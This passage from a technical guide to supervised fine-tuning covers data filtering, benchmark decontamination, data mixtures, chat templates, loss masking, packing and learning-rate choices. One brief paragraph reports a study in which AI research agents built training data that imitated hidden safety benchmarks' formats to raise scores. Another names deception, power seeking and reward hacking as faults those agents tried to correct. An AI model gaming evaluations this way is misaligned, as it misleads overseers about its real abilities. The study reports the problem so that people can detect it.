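Filters built for web pages can remove good examples from instruction data. A rule that removes very short text would delete a correct one-letter answer to a multiple-choice question, and a rule that requires mostly Arabic text would delete an Arabic answer with English reasoning. The Jais team therefore used separate checks for conversations, covering format, duplicates, offensive content, the assistant's identity, and agreement between the reasoning and the answer. An automatically flagged example could be removed from the SFT data only after the whole record had been read, and refusals and educational answers on sensitive subjects were kept.

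The agreement check covered 10.4 million turns and flagged 2.5% of them. Two Arabic instruction sets, one of them in Arabizi (Arabic written in Latin letters), accounted for 87% of the flags. Such a concentration points to a fault in how a dataset was made, and fixing the source is better than deleting the worst examples one by one. The team restored the two sets with 3.55% and 2.40% of their rows removed. It did not filter its tool-use data this way, although that data had about 14,000 flags.

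A program can check an answer more strictly than a language model can when the answer has a checkable form. For 43,780 Arabic prompts with requirements such as an exact number of certain letters, the team wrote a checking program for each of 70 types of requirement and sampled responses until one passed. The programs couldn't check whether a response did what the user had asked, so filtering with them alone could have taught the model to meet the requirements while ignoring the request. A language model therefore judged each prompt together with a response that had passed, and the most common reason for rejection was that the response ignored the request.

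Deduplication also depends on which text the developer compares. In records of a model searching Wikipedia, which the team used before SFT, a standard comparison of the full text would have removed 2,177 records as near-duplicates. Almost all were false matches, because different questions had retrieved the same articles. When the team left out the retrieved text, the comparison removed one record. Duplicates can also go unnoticed when two datasets store the same conversation in different formats, so Raj and colleagues converted everything to one format before comparing.

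Checking examples one at a time cannot catch every fault. After SFT on this heavily filtered mixture, the six Jais models fell into repetitive loops in an average of 13.8% of test responses, up from 8.2% just before SFT. The tests used settings that make loops more likely, and the team mostly fixed the problem in a short later stage. Developers still need to read long outputs from the trained model, even when the data looks clean.

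### Removing benchmark questions

If test questions appear in the training data, a model can score well by remembering the answers. The usual remedy is to search the data for text that overlaps with the tests. The Jais team looked for matching runs of eight tokens, after removing differences in Arabic spelling that don't affect meaning. Eight tokens cover about four Arabic words with the Jais tokenizer but fewer than two with a common alternative, which would make chance matches very common.

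An overlap with a benchmark doesn't prove that a question has leaked. Verses from the Quran appear in both the benchmarks and thousands of ordinary documents, so the team reviewed such matches before removing anything. It then dropped 3,272 of 33.1 million SFT examples, about 0.01%. The removal rate was highest in a poetry set, at 1.45%.

This search cannot find paraphrased or translated questions. That is a serious gap for Jais 3, because its training data includes a lot of machine-translated English and some Arabic benchmarks are translations of English ones. The pool also contains 102,988 examples under the heading "Synthetic ArabicMMLU", named after an Arabic benchmark. Training on questions written in the style of a test can raise a model's score by making the format familiar, even if none of the questions are copied from the test. Tests in a different format, or written after the data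 was complete, give a better estimate of what the model has learned.

AI agents have used the same shortcut. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents devised training methods to improve a model's scores on safety benchmarks they could not see. A monitor found that for 10 of the 1,601 methods, an agent had built training data that imitated a benchmark's format. The monitor may have missed others.

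### Setting the shares

The Jais mixture divides its tokens as follows. "Replay" here means data from K2 Horizon's own earlier training, which the team included to protect existing abilities.

| Category | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Arabic instructions, culture and safety | 25.1% |
| Replay | 25.0% |
| Questions about long documents | 17.3% |
| English chat, code, mathematics and science | 14.5% |
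| Tool use and other multi-step tasks | 14.2% |
| Translation and Arabizi | 3.9% |

A category's share of tokens can differ greatly from its share of examples. Questions about long documents account for 17.3% of the tokens but less than 1% of the examples, because they average about 47,000 tokens each. Dolci Instruct's published counts are by prompt, with about 22% logic puzzles and other reasoning problems, 21% chat and precise instructions, 15% code, 13% mathematics and 11% tool use. Comparing these figures with the Jais shares would require the length of each example. Raj and colleagues, whose mixture is 64% English and 36% Indian languages by rows, also warn that row shares do not measure how many tokens the model sees. When training averages the loss over tokens, a developer who balances only the number of examples can give long ones far more influence than intended.

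To choose how much of each kind of data to include in Dolci Instruct, Ettinger and colleagues started with a base mix of 100,000 examples, added one kind of data at a time and trained OLMo 2, the previous generation of their model, on each version. The table gives some of the results, and its average covers eight benchmarks, including four that aren't shown.

| Data added to the base mix | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Code (HumanEval) | Precise instructions (IFEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval) | Average of eight |
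|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.1 | 23.2 | 61.7 | 5.8 | 29.0 |
| Precise instructions | 42.2 | 14.6 | 74.1 | 5.5 | 30.7 |
| Mathematics | 39.7 | 18.3 | 54.0 | 5.4 | 29.3 |
| Code | 28.2 | 26.8 | 57.3 | 5.8 | 28.7 |
| WildChat | 32.2 | 23.2 | 59.7 | 19.2 | 30.9 |
| Safety | 28.2 | 14.0 | 56.0 | 6.8 | 27.0 |

Each addition helped most on its own kind of task, but most additions lowered scores on other tasks. Mathematics data, for instance, lowered the score for precise instructions by 7.7 points. The 3.6-point gain on HumanEval from code data is less certain, since it amounts to about six of 164 problems. The average is also a poor basis for deciding what to include, because safety data lowered it by two points but none of the eight benchmarks measures safety. Results on OLMo 2 may not fully apply to Olmo 3, which is a much stronger model.

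The order of training may matter as well as the mixture. Ettinger and colleagues ran SFT on Dolci Instruct with the 7-billion-weight model, with and without earlier SFT on long reasoning traces. The earlier stage raised the average over ten benchmarks from 44.5 to 47.8, with gains of 5.6 points on competition mathematics and 4.9 on HumanEval but almost none on chat. The resulting model still gave short answers, with no remnants of the reasoning traces. Because it received more training in total, the test doesn't separate the effect of the order from that of the extra data, but it does show that a model can keep some benefit from reasoning examples after a later stage teaches it to answer directly.

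### Data the base model already finds likely

A mixing experiment requires a training run for every candidate, so a measure that predicts the result in advance would save a lot of computing. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) looked for one in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*. They fine-tuned twelve base models with roughly 7 to 9 billion weights, built mainly for English, Chinese or Japanese, on ten English datasets that covered general requests, code, mathematics and older language tasks. Each main run used 1,000 examples from one dataset, and variations in method and size brought the total to 1,070 runs. The main results cover twelve benchmarks and ten of the models, leaving out two models because their test conditions were inconsistent.

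The best predictor was perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token:

perplexity = exp(mean loss)

A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens. The French translation in the earlier worked example had a mean loss of 1.07, which gives a perplexity of 2.9. Harada and colleagues found that for many models and tasks, datasets with lower perplexity for the base model led to larger gains. The average length of the examples was only modestly related to the results, and similarity of wording and meaning between a dataset and a benchmark was almost unrelated to them (a correlation of 0.112, not statistically significant).

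Such a correlation can help a developer decide which datasets to try first, but it cannot show that low perplexity causes the gains, because the datasets differ in many other ways. Alpaca and UltraChat, which improved most benchmarks, consist of full answers written by language models. The FLAN subsets, which lowered most scores, come from older tasks and often have very short answers. An assistant's style could lower perplexity and separately improve benchmark scores. Testing many models helps show that the pattern isn't peculiar to one of them, but there are still only ten datasets. A direct test would keep the prompts and the content of the answers the same and change only how likely the wording is.

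The relation must also fail at some point, because a dataset that the model already predicts perfectly produces no gradient, so the model would learn nothing from it. Low perplexity is useful only among examples that contain something worth learning. Perplexity also depends on how a tokenizer divides the text, so comparing several datasets on one model is safer than comparing one dataset across several models.

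The subject of the data still matters, despite the weak result for similarity. In the same experiments, mathematics data helped most on mathematics and code data on code, in line with the results for OLMo 2. The similarity analysis tested whether datasets whose text resembled the benchmarks gave larger average gains, and an average can hide an effect on a single skill. A developer who wants to improve a particular weak skill should first find datasets on that subject, then use perplexity to compare them.

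### How many examples are enough

The Jais mixture contains about 54,000 times as many tokens as LIMA's 1,000 examples. Several experiments suggest that more examples of the same kind often add little. Harada and colleagues trained three of their models on 1,000 and on 20,000 examples from each dataset and found no consistent advantage for the larger sets. In their tests, LIMA brought smaller gains than 1,000 examples from Alpaca or UltraChat, so a small set could work without careful selection by hand.

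Chen and colleagues had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct one of ten faults, such as deception or agreeing with a user's false belief, in small open models. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one processor. The researchers could recover the size of the training set for 1,449 of the 1,601 methods and compared it with the safety score. For seven of the ten faults, size was almost unrelated to the score, with rank correlations between −0.12 and 0.11, where 1 would mean that larger sets always scored higher.

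Power seeking was the clear exception. The lowest-scoring tenth of its methods used an average of 286 examples and the highest-scoring tenth used 530, with a correlation of 0.64. Hallucination had a similar correlation, but its averages were 2,730 and 2,845, too close to matter in practice. The relation was also positive for reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored, but this result was based on only 34 methods.

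Chen and colleagues caution that the sizes come from the agents' written descriptions, which may differ from what the code loaded, and that the comparison is observational. Better methods also differed in their training objective, filtering and settings, so the result doesn't show that adding data to a fixed method would fail to help. The agents also chose the sizes themselves. If each chose roughly enough data for its method, size and score would be unrelated even if too little data would have lowered scores. Typical sizes ranged from about 300 to 2,800 examples, and only a little over half of the methods relied mainly on SFT, so we can't tell from this result whether an assistant needs thousands of examples or millions.

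The same paper includes a test on a much stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had already been through some supervised training, including on alignment data. Claude Sonnet 5 designed the training data for this test, and its best set of about 2,400 examples brought the model to 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the released version. Because the small set corrected an already capable assistant, the result is weak evidence of how much data it takes to make one.

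Large mixtures make more sense when seen as collections of smaller ones. The Jais data has to cover several dialects, two scripts, tool use, documents of up to 128,000 tokens, and answers both with and without reasoning. A thousand examples can't cover all of that, and Raghavendra and colleagues found that reasoning in particular keeps improving with more examples. Token totals also exaggerate the difference in size, because they include text that the loss mask leaves out. Raj and colleagues scheduled 80.5 billion token positions, including padding, and estimate that only about 15 billion counted towards the loss.

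A model that does well after training on a large mixture might have done as well with less data. A developer can test this by training separate models on a tenth, a third and all of one category while keeping the rest of the data fixed. Each ability needs its own score, because an average can hide one skill that is still improving when several others have levelled off.

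## Turning conversations into training examples

A language model reads a single sequence of tokens, so developers must convert each conversation in the instruction data into one. The chat template does this with a fixed pattern of special tokens that mark who is speaking and where each turn ends. The loss mask determines which tokens count towards the SFT loss. A mistake in either can spoil good data and is easy to miss, because training usually finishes without an error message.

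### One conversation as tokens

Suppose a user asks "Capital of France?" and the assistant answers "Paris." The user then asks "And Spain?" and the assistant answers "Madrid." We count every word and punctuation mark as one token. In ChatML, a common template, each turn starts with an opening marker, the speaker's role and a newline, and ends with a closing marker and another newline. With one more token to mark the beginning of the sequence, the conversation is 32 tokens long.

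| Positions | Tokens | Trained on? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beginning-of-sequence token | No |
| 2–10 | First question, with its role and markers | No |
| 11–13 | Opening marker, the word "assistant", newline | No |
| 14–16 | "Paris", full stop, closing marker | Yes |
| 17 | Newline | No |
| 18–25 | Second question, with its role and markers | No |
| 26–28 | Opening marker, the word "assistant", newline | No |
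| 29–31 | "Madrid", full stop, closing marker | Yes |
| 32 | Newline | No |

Only six tokens count towards the loss, but the model still takes the others as input. "And Spain?" makes sense only after the first question. The assistant's opening marker doesn't need training because the software that runs the finished model adds it before the model starts to answer. The model must learn to produce the closing marker, though, to end its turn.

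In *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), the training code builds the mask by applying the template to everything before the assistant's answer, including the opening marker, and counting the resulting tokens. It labels those positions −100 so that the loss function ignores them. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), an account of how the company built its SmolLM3 model, instead uses a template that marks the region to train on. In its example of 46 tokens, 28 count towards the loss, including the assistant's opening marker and role. Projects that both train "on the assistant only" can therefore use different masks, though training on the marker and role is probably harmless because they are easy to predict.

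### Training on one speaker or both

Computing the loss on all tokens also trains the model to write the user's messages. Hugging Face compared SmolLM3 with and without masking of user turns and found that masking improved scores by only a few points in most cases. The gain was largest on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, perhaps because masking made the model less likely to repeat the prompt.

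Masking the prompts doesn't always help. *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 30,000 synthetic examples with and without masking. Masking lowered the average score from 39.4 to 38.7, and from 31.8 to 29.7 excluding English and French. A model trained on little text in a language may benefit from training on the questions too, although differences this small could also be due to chance.

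There are options between the two. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) proposes giving prompt tokens a weight λₚ and response tokens a weight λᵣ:

L = −(λₚ Σ log p(prompt token) + λᵣ Σ log p(response token)) / N

N is the number of tokens with a non-zero weight. The usual SFT loss has λₚ = 0 and λᵣ = 1. The paper argues for other values on the grounds that a model trained only on responses may overfit to their common patterns and learn too little about unfamiliar prompts.

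The same conversations can also train a model to play the user if the mask is reversed. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) does this by training only on the user's turns.

### System prompts, tools and reasoning traces

A system prompt is a message before the conversation that gives the assistant standing instructions, such as a role to play. Developers usually mask it but keep it in the sequence so that the model learns to adapt its answers to it. The *Jais 3* template also puts tool definitions in the system prompt.

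Tool calls are part of the assistant's turn, so the Jais team trained on them but masked the results the tools returned. In real use, the tool supplies those results, and a model trained to predict them could learn to invent them. Raj and colleagues also keep each chain of calls and results in one example, so that every action follows the information that led to it.

Many models can answer with or without a reasoning trace, and the template controls which. In Jais 3, a tag at the start of the assistant's turn sets the mode. The team masked this tag because the serving program supplies it, but trained on the tag that closes the trace so that the model would learn when to stop reasoning. In the NVIDIA model described in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), an empty reasoning block before the answer turns reasoning off.

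Reasoning from earlier turns is harder to handle. The template in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) keeps a reasoning trace while the model works through a series of tool calls, then drops it when the user sends a new message. This saves space, but a single training sequence can't match real use at every turn, because the trace has to be present when the model learns to write it and absent when the model learns to write its answer to the next message.

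One solution is to make a separate example for each turn. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes this method for the reasoning version of a 12-billion-weight model. Each conversation is split into up to five examples that end at successive turns, and the loss is computed only on the last assistant turn of each example. Training used about 167 billion tokens, compared with 47 billion for the version without reasoning, although the reasoning traces account for part of the difference. Hugging Face used a simpler method for SmolLM3 and kept the traces from all turns during training.

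The data also has to include reasoning in later turns. An early version of SmolLM3 failed to switch reasoning on after the first turn. Hugging Face fixed this by expanding single-turn instructions into multi-turn conversations, with another model writing the added instructions and the reasoning traces.

### Choosing a template

Small changes to a template usually have small effects on benchmark scores. *Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its assistant, compares five templates, using Llama 3.0 and an early version of the training data. Four of them averaged between 52.6 and 53.0, while Llama 3's own template averaged 51.6. When the team later trained its 8-billion-weight model with five random seeds, the averages varied by 0.3 points. The differences among the top four are therefore too small to mean much, but the gap between them and Llama 3's template may be real.

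The highest-scoring template replaced the newline after each assistant message with an end token. The team instead chose a template that scored 52.8, because the top one could have caused inconsistencies in later stages of training. Compatibility with later training and with serving software matters more in choosing a template than a few tenths of a point.

A base model may also have trouble learning markers it has rarely seen. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B did not follow the chat template under LoRA until the researchers also applied LoRA to the final layer, which produces the token scores. The base Qwen3-8B already used its template correctly. Before a long LoRA run, it is worth checking that the model can produce the closing marker.

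Developers who train an existing assistant further should keep its template, which can also affect safety behaviour. *The Future of Facts* (2026) taught facts to finished assistants as plain text, and the models became much worse at following instructions. It avoided this by putting each training sentence inside a user message. The usual format, with a question from the user and the fact as the answer, did not give strong results for its purpose.

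### Packing several conversations together

Conversations vary greatly in length, but the examples in a batch must have the same number of tokens. The simplest solution is to fill the shorter ones with padding tokens, which wastes computation. Packing instead joins several conversations into one long sequence. In Hugging Face's tests, packing made training three to five times faster.

Packing also reduces the number of training steps per epoch. A batch of 128 packed sequences held up to 33 times as many tokens as a batch of 128 single conversations. At the 33-fold increase, an epoch of 100,000 conversations would take about 24 steps instead of about 780. At a batch size of 128, packing lowered SmolLM3's IFEval score considerably, and average scores dropped once the batch size went above 32. Having fewer updates is a likely cause, so it makes sense to try fewer sequences per batch before concluding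 that packing itself does harm.

The model can also read one conversation while it learns to answer the next, unless the developer prevents it. *Threshold Filtering Packing for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2024) calls this cross-contamination. *Packing Analysis* (2024) found that packing a dataset of only single-turn conversations can greatly lower scores on tests that put worked examples in the prompt. A plausible reason is that the model learns to ignore earlier text because that text was usually irrelevant in training.

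The Jais team avoided the problem by restricting attention so that each token draws only on earlier tokens in the same conversation. Their packing program never splits a conversation, and they removed the 6,917 conversations (0.03% of the data) that were longer than the limit of 131,072 tokens. Removing them was better than cutting them short, since a conversation without its ending doesn't train the model to stop.

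### Averaging the loss

Suppose a batch contains a response of 10 tokens with a total loss of ℓ₁ and a response of 1,000 tokens with a total loss of ℓ₂. There are two common ways to average them:

over all tokens: L = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂) / 1,010

within each response first: L = ½ (ℓ₁/10 + ℓ₂/1,000)

The first formula weights every token by 1/1,010. The second weights each token of the short response by 1/20 and each token of the long one by 1/2,000, so a token of the short response counts 100 times as much. If the mean loss per token is 2.0 in the short response and 0.5 in the long one, the first formula gives a loss of 0.51 and the second gives 1.25.

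Either choice can be reasonable. Averaging over tokens lets long reasoning traces dominate the training, while averaging within responses gives a one-line answer as much influence as a long proof. Problems arise when the choice is an unintended effect of the software, as can happen with gradient accumulation, which saves memory by computing the gradient on several small batches before each update. For instance, four batches of eight examples stand in for one batch of 32, as Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation* explains.

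Much training software computed the mean loss of each small batch and averaged those means. When each small batch contains one response, this is the second formula. A setting meant only to save memory therefore changed how much each example counted. Averaging across several processors can have the same effect.

Daniel and Michael (2024), in *Bugs in LLM Training*, reproduced the error by splitting batches of 16 in different ways. The more they split a batch, the higher the training loss, and the difference disappeared when they removed the division by the number of tokens. Their proof that the error always raises the loss assumes that all sequences have the same total loss. If we swap the two mean losses in the example above, the second formula still gives 1.25 but the first gives 1.99, so the error can also lower the loss. The correct method is to add up the loss over all the small batches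 and divide once by their total number of tokens. Hugging Face added this method to its software, as described in *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024).

The Tülu 3 team found the problem when models trained with its own software, Open-Instruct, did worse than models trained elsewhere. It switched to summing the token losses without dividing, which gives every token the same weight however the software splits the batch. This generally improved performance on the team's early data mixtures. A sum is much larger than a mean, so the team had to search for a new learning rate, and it settled on 5 × 10⁻⁶ for its tests on Llama 3.0. A learning rate copied from a project that sums may therefore not suit one that averages. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that Open-Instruct still summed by default in late 2025.

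Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the averaging error in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*. They found it in OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory, two widely used training programs. Fixing it when training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics raised the average score from 48.3 to 49.1, which is within the variation between their three runs. Fixing a second bug alone, which discarded the gradients of all but the first small batch, raised the score to 53.4, and fixing both raised it to 54.0. The averaging error could have a larger effect on data that mixes one-line answers with long traces.

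### Formatting faults and how to find them

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Answers continue until they reach the length limit | The end token was masked or cut off, or the serving program stops at a different one | Print the last trained token of several examples and compare it with the serving program's stop token |
| The model answers, then writes the user's next turn | User turns counted towards the loss, or the serving program ignores the closing marker | Convert only the trained tokens back to text and look for the user's words, then check the stop token |
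| Training looks normal but answers are poor in use | The serving template differs from the training template | Put one conversation through both and compare the token numbers |
| The model ignores its system prompt | The formatting code dropped system prompts | Read complete formatted examples and ask the model to play an obvious character |
| The model invents tool results | Tool results counted towards the loss, or the serving program doesn't stop after a call | Check the trained tokens of a conversation with tools, then check where generation stops |

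An end token can go missing in ways that are hard to see in the original data. Hugging Face's fine-tuning software uses the end token as padding if the tokenizer has no padding token, according to its guide, *SFT Trainer*. Any code that masks padding by searching for that token will then also mask the real end of each response. The guide also notes that some Qwen base models come with a chat template but need their end token changed to match the template's closing marker.

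Even a one-character difference between the training and serving formats, such as a missing newline or an extra space, can make a model much worse after reinforcement learning, according to *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026). During that training, the developers' software formats the conversation with the serving template after each response and stops if the result doesn't exactly match the stored text. The same test works for SFT, but it should compare token IDs as well as text, because the tokenizer can add a second beginning-of-sequence token. In a 2024 talk summarised by AI Engineer, Unsloth's Daniel Han reported that Llama 3 models trained with two of these tokens were less accurate when prompts contained only one.

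Benchmarks can miss such faults. An early SmolLM3 model had reasonable scores but ignored requests to talk like a pirate. Hugging Face found that a bug had removed the custom system prompt from every training example, including the ones written to teach the model to play characters. Fixing the bug did not change the benchmark scores.

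## Setting the learning rate, batch size and number of epochs

The learning rate usually matters more than the batch size or the number of epochs. The right rate depends on the training method. LoRA typically needs a rate 10 to 30 times higher than full fine-tuning does, so a rate copied from a project that used a different method can ruin a run or leave the model undertrained.

### Rates that are too low or too high

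Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, trained Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on 100,000 mathematics examples using LoRA at rank 128. They varied only the learning rate and batch size, and ran each setting three times. The table shows some of the results as average percentage accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks.

| Learning rate | Batch of 16 | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 |
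|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.8 | 6.9 | 5.7 |
| 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 15.5 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 20.0 | 17.5 | 15.9 |
| 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 18.0 | 20.5 | 19.6 |
| 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 11.7 | 19.8 | 20.3 |
| 2.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.5 | 13.3 | 17.0 |
| 6.3 × 10⁻³ | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With a batch size of 64, accuracy fell by about a third when the learning rate was a tenth of the best value, and to zero when it was ten times the best value. When the rate is too high, the steps overshoot. When it is too low, training moves the weights in useful directions but ends before they have moved far enough. This is easy to miss because the loss still falls smoothly throughout.

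A simple case shows why overshooting has a threshold. Near a minimum, the loss along one direction is roughly ½λw², where w is the distance from the minimum and λ is the curvature. The gradient is λw, so a step with learning rate η gives

new w = w − ηλw = (1 − ηλ)w

If the curvature λ is 10 and the learning rate η is 0.05, each step halves the weight's distance from the minimum. If η is 0.25, each step multiplies the distance by −1.5, so the weight lands on the other side of the minimum and farther away than before. The weight diverges when η is above a threshold of 2/λ. A real network has many directions with different curvatures. The most sharply curved direction limits the learning rate, and training progresses slowly along the flattest ones at any rate below that limit. Adam rescales each step, which changes the threshold but doesn't remove it.

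Curvature also differs between training methods, so a learning rate that suits one method can make another perform badly. Lee and colleagues compared ordinary LoRA with nine proposed improvements, searching for the best rate for each, and found that the best scores were within 1–2% of each other. One variant, PiSSA, starts the adapter from the main components of the original weights. On a small Qwen model, it had about ten times the curvature of ordinary LoRA at the start of training and needed a rate about ten times lower. Of 64 earlier papers on LoRA variants, 46 reported results at only one fixed learning rate. A higher score than LoRA is weak evidence that a new method is better unless the learning rate was tuned separately for each.

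### Settings from published models

Developers of large models often publish their SFT settings. The table covers full fine-tuning of the six Jais 3 models, Motif 3 and Mellum 2. Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026) describe Mellum 2, a coding model from JetBrains, in *Mellum 2 Technical Report*. AdamW is a common version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. Muon adjusts each weight matrix as a whole instead of each weight separately.

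| Model | Weights (billions) | Optimiser | Peak learning rate | Tokens per update | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jais 3 | 0.9 | AdamW | 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.2 million | 1 |
| Jais 3 | 3.7 | AdamW | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.2 million | 1 |
| Jais 3 | 7 | AdamW | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.2 million | 1 |
| Jais 3 | 32 | AdamW | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.2 million | 1 |
| Jais 3 | 36 | AdamW | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.2 million | 1 |
| Jais 3 | 375 | AdamW | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.2 million | 1 |
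| Mellum 2 | 12 | Muon | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.4 million | 3 |
| Motif 3 | 314 | Same setup as in pretraining | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 33 million | Several stages with different data |

Mellum 2, Motif 3 and the Jais models with 36 and 375 billion weights are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their weights for each token. This helps explain why the 36-billion-weight Jais model has the same learning rate as the one with 3.7 billion.

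All of these rates are between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, but they differ in how they compare with the rates used earlier in training. Kojic and colleagues fine-tuned Mellum 2 at a tenth of its peak pretraining rate. The SFT rate in *Motif 3* is also a tenth of the pretraining peak, and it equals the final rate of the last pretraining stage. According to *Jais 3*, the team trained six models on Arabic and English text just before SFT, then kept the same peak rate for SFT in five of them. They lowered it only for the largest model, from 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.0 × 10⁻⁵.

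A published learning rate worked, but it was not necessarily the best one. These projects also used thousands of powerful processors between them and batches of millions of tokens. A developer with 5,000 examples and one machine needs evidence from smaller runs.

### Two sweeps

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) describes a sweep of several learning rates on 14 Llama and Qwen models. The company trained each model on the Tülu 3 instruction data with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, kept the learning rate constant during each run, and compared runs by their loss. It then fitted a formula to the best rates and found that the best rate for LoRA was 9.8 times the best rate for full fine-tuning, regardless of model size. Tests of reinforcement learning gave a similar ratio.

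O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, ran a sweep on nine Qwen3 and Llama base models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights. Their data came from four tasks, labelled security, leasing, support and docs, that customers of their company, Baseten, use in production. For each task, a model had drafted responses and revised them until they passed an evaluation built with the customer. Every run trained on 5,000 examples for one epoch.

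Of the 1,008 planned runs, 720 used LoRA, with five learning rates from 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻³ and four batch sizes from 8 to 64. The other 288 used full fine-tuning, with four learning rates from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ and batch sizes of 16 or 64. A run counted only if it ended with a lower validation loss than the original model, and 970 did.

The best LoRA learning rate was about 10⁻³ for every model size in both families, roughly 33 times the best rate for full fine-tuning, which was near 3 × 10⁻⁵. Using 10⁻³ for every LoRA run would have raised the validation loss by less than 0.01 nats compared with tuning the rate for each case separately. An increase of 0.01 nats means the model gives the correct tokens about 1% less probability on average.

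All 38 runs that failed to improve on the original model used LoRA at 3 × 10⁻³, the highest rate in the sweep. Every Llama 3.1 8B run at this rate failed. The recommended LoRA rate is only one step of the sweep below a rate that can make training fail on a larger model, so if a developer is unsure, it is safer to try lower rates before higher ones.

O'Neill and colleagues also tested these defaults on three mixture-of-experts models left out of the fit. On a 30-billion-weight model, 10⁻³ was the best LoRA rate in 13 of 16 cases. On an 80-billion-weight model, they first ran full fine-tuning at 10⁻⁴, which was too high, but at 4 × 10⁻⁵ its loss came within 0.003 nats of LoRA's. That model replaces ordinary attention in three quarters of its layers with Gated DeltaNet, which carries a running summary of the text. The result suggests that SFT settings can still work after such a change in design,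 though one model is not much evidence. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, built a model with the same proportion of Gated DeltaNet layers and reused Olmo 3's post-training recipe for it.

### A formula for the rate

Both sweeps summarise their results with a formula based on the model's hidden size, or width, which is how many numbers the network uses to represent each token between layers:

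LR = C · M · (2000 / hidden size)^p

C sets the overall level, and 2000 is an arbitrary reference width. M is 1 for full fine-tuning and larger for LoRA. The exponent p determines how quickly the best learning rate falls as models get wider, and can differ between model families and between LoRA and full fine-tuning. *LoRA Without Regret* prints the formula without C, so that version gives relative learning rates but not their actual values.

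For full fine-tuning of Qwen3 models, O'Neill and colleagues estimated p at 0.27. Their fit gives a rate of 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ at a width of 2,048. At a width of 4,096, the rate becomes

3.8 × 10⁻⁵ × (2,048 / 4,096)^0.27 ≈ 3.2 × 10⁻⁵

Doubling the width lowers the rate by only 17%. The 95% interval for p runs from 0 to 0.75, so the rate at the larger width could be anywhere from 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ to 3.8 × 10⁻⁵. The choice within that range probably matters little. When O'Neill and colleagues tested the prediction for width 2,048 on the 30-billion-weight model, the best rate in the sweep was 3 × 10⁻⁵ in six of eight cases, and using 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ raised the loss by 0.005 nats. For Llama, the estimate of p was zero, with a wider interval.

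The Jais learning rates fall much faster with model size than the formula implies. From the smallest model to the largest, the width grows fourfold, from 1,536 to 6,144, and the learning rate drops to an eighth. The formula with p = 0.27 would lower it by less than a third. The Jais team carried its rates over from an earlier training stage, so they don't show that the formula is wrong. But the formula is based on short runs on narrow tasks, using models with at most 32 billion weights, so applying it to a long run of a very large model is a guess.

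### Why the LoRA ratios differ

A fixed ratio between the learning rates for LoRA and full fine-tuning has no firm basis in theory. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (Chen, Villar and Hayou, 2026) derives how the best rates should change with the model's width n. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η per step, almost regardless of the size of its gradient. In full fine-tuning, each output of a layer is a sum over n inputs. If the weight changes all shift the output in the same direction, it moves by about ηn, so η has to shrink as 1/n to keep that shift the same size as n grows.

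LoRA adds (α/r)BA to the original weights, and B normally starts at zero. After a few steps, the updates to A have moved each of its r outputs by about ηn. B has moved by about η, so the output of the layer changes by about

(α/r) × r × η × ηn = αη²n

To keep this steady, η only has to shrink as 1/√n. The ratio between the two best rates should then grow as √n, doubling when the width quadruples.

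Neither sweep matches this prediction well. Thinking Machines found the same ratio of LoRA rate to full fine-tuning rate at every width. O'Neill and colleagues found that for Qwen3 the LoRA rate stayed flat while the full fine-tuning rate drifted down, so the ratio grew, but too little to distinguish from chance. The theory assumes a simplified optimiser, a single training example and one trainable layer, and it predicts how the rates scale, not their actual values. Another derivation that Thinking Machines tried gave a ratio of the hidden size divided by 2α. For a width of 4,096 and α = 32, that is 64, far from the measured 10.

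The theory is more useful for showing that the best LoRA rate depends on LoRA's other settings. If B starts at random values and A at zero, and the factor α/r is fixed at 1, the best LoRA rate should scale in the same way as the rate for full fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues found that the two rates coincided when they trained Llama 3.2 1B on Tülu 3 data this way. With the usual initialization, where A is random and B is zero, and the factor still fixed at 1, the best LoRA rate fell as the rank rose. The rule that LoRA needs ten times the rate of full fine-tuning therefore applies to one common setup. Lee and colleagues also fixed the factor at 1, so the rates in their table don't transfer directly to software with a different default.

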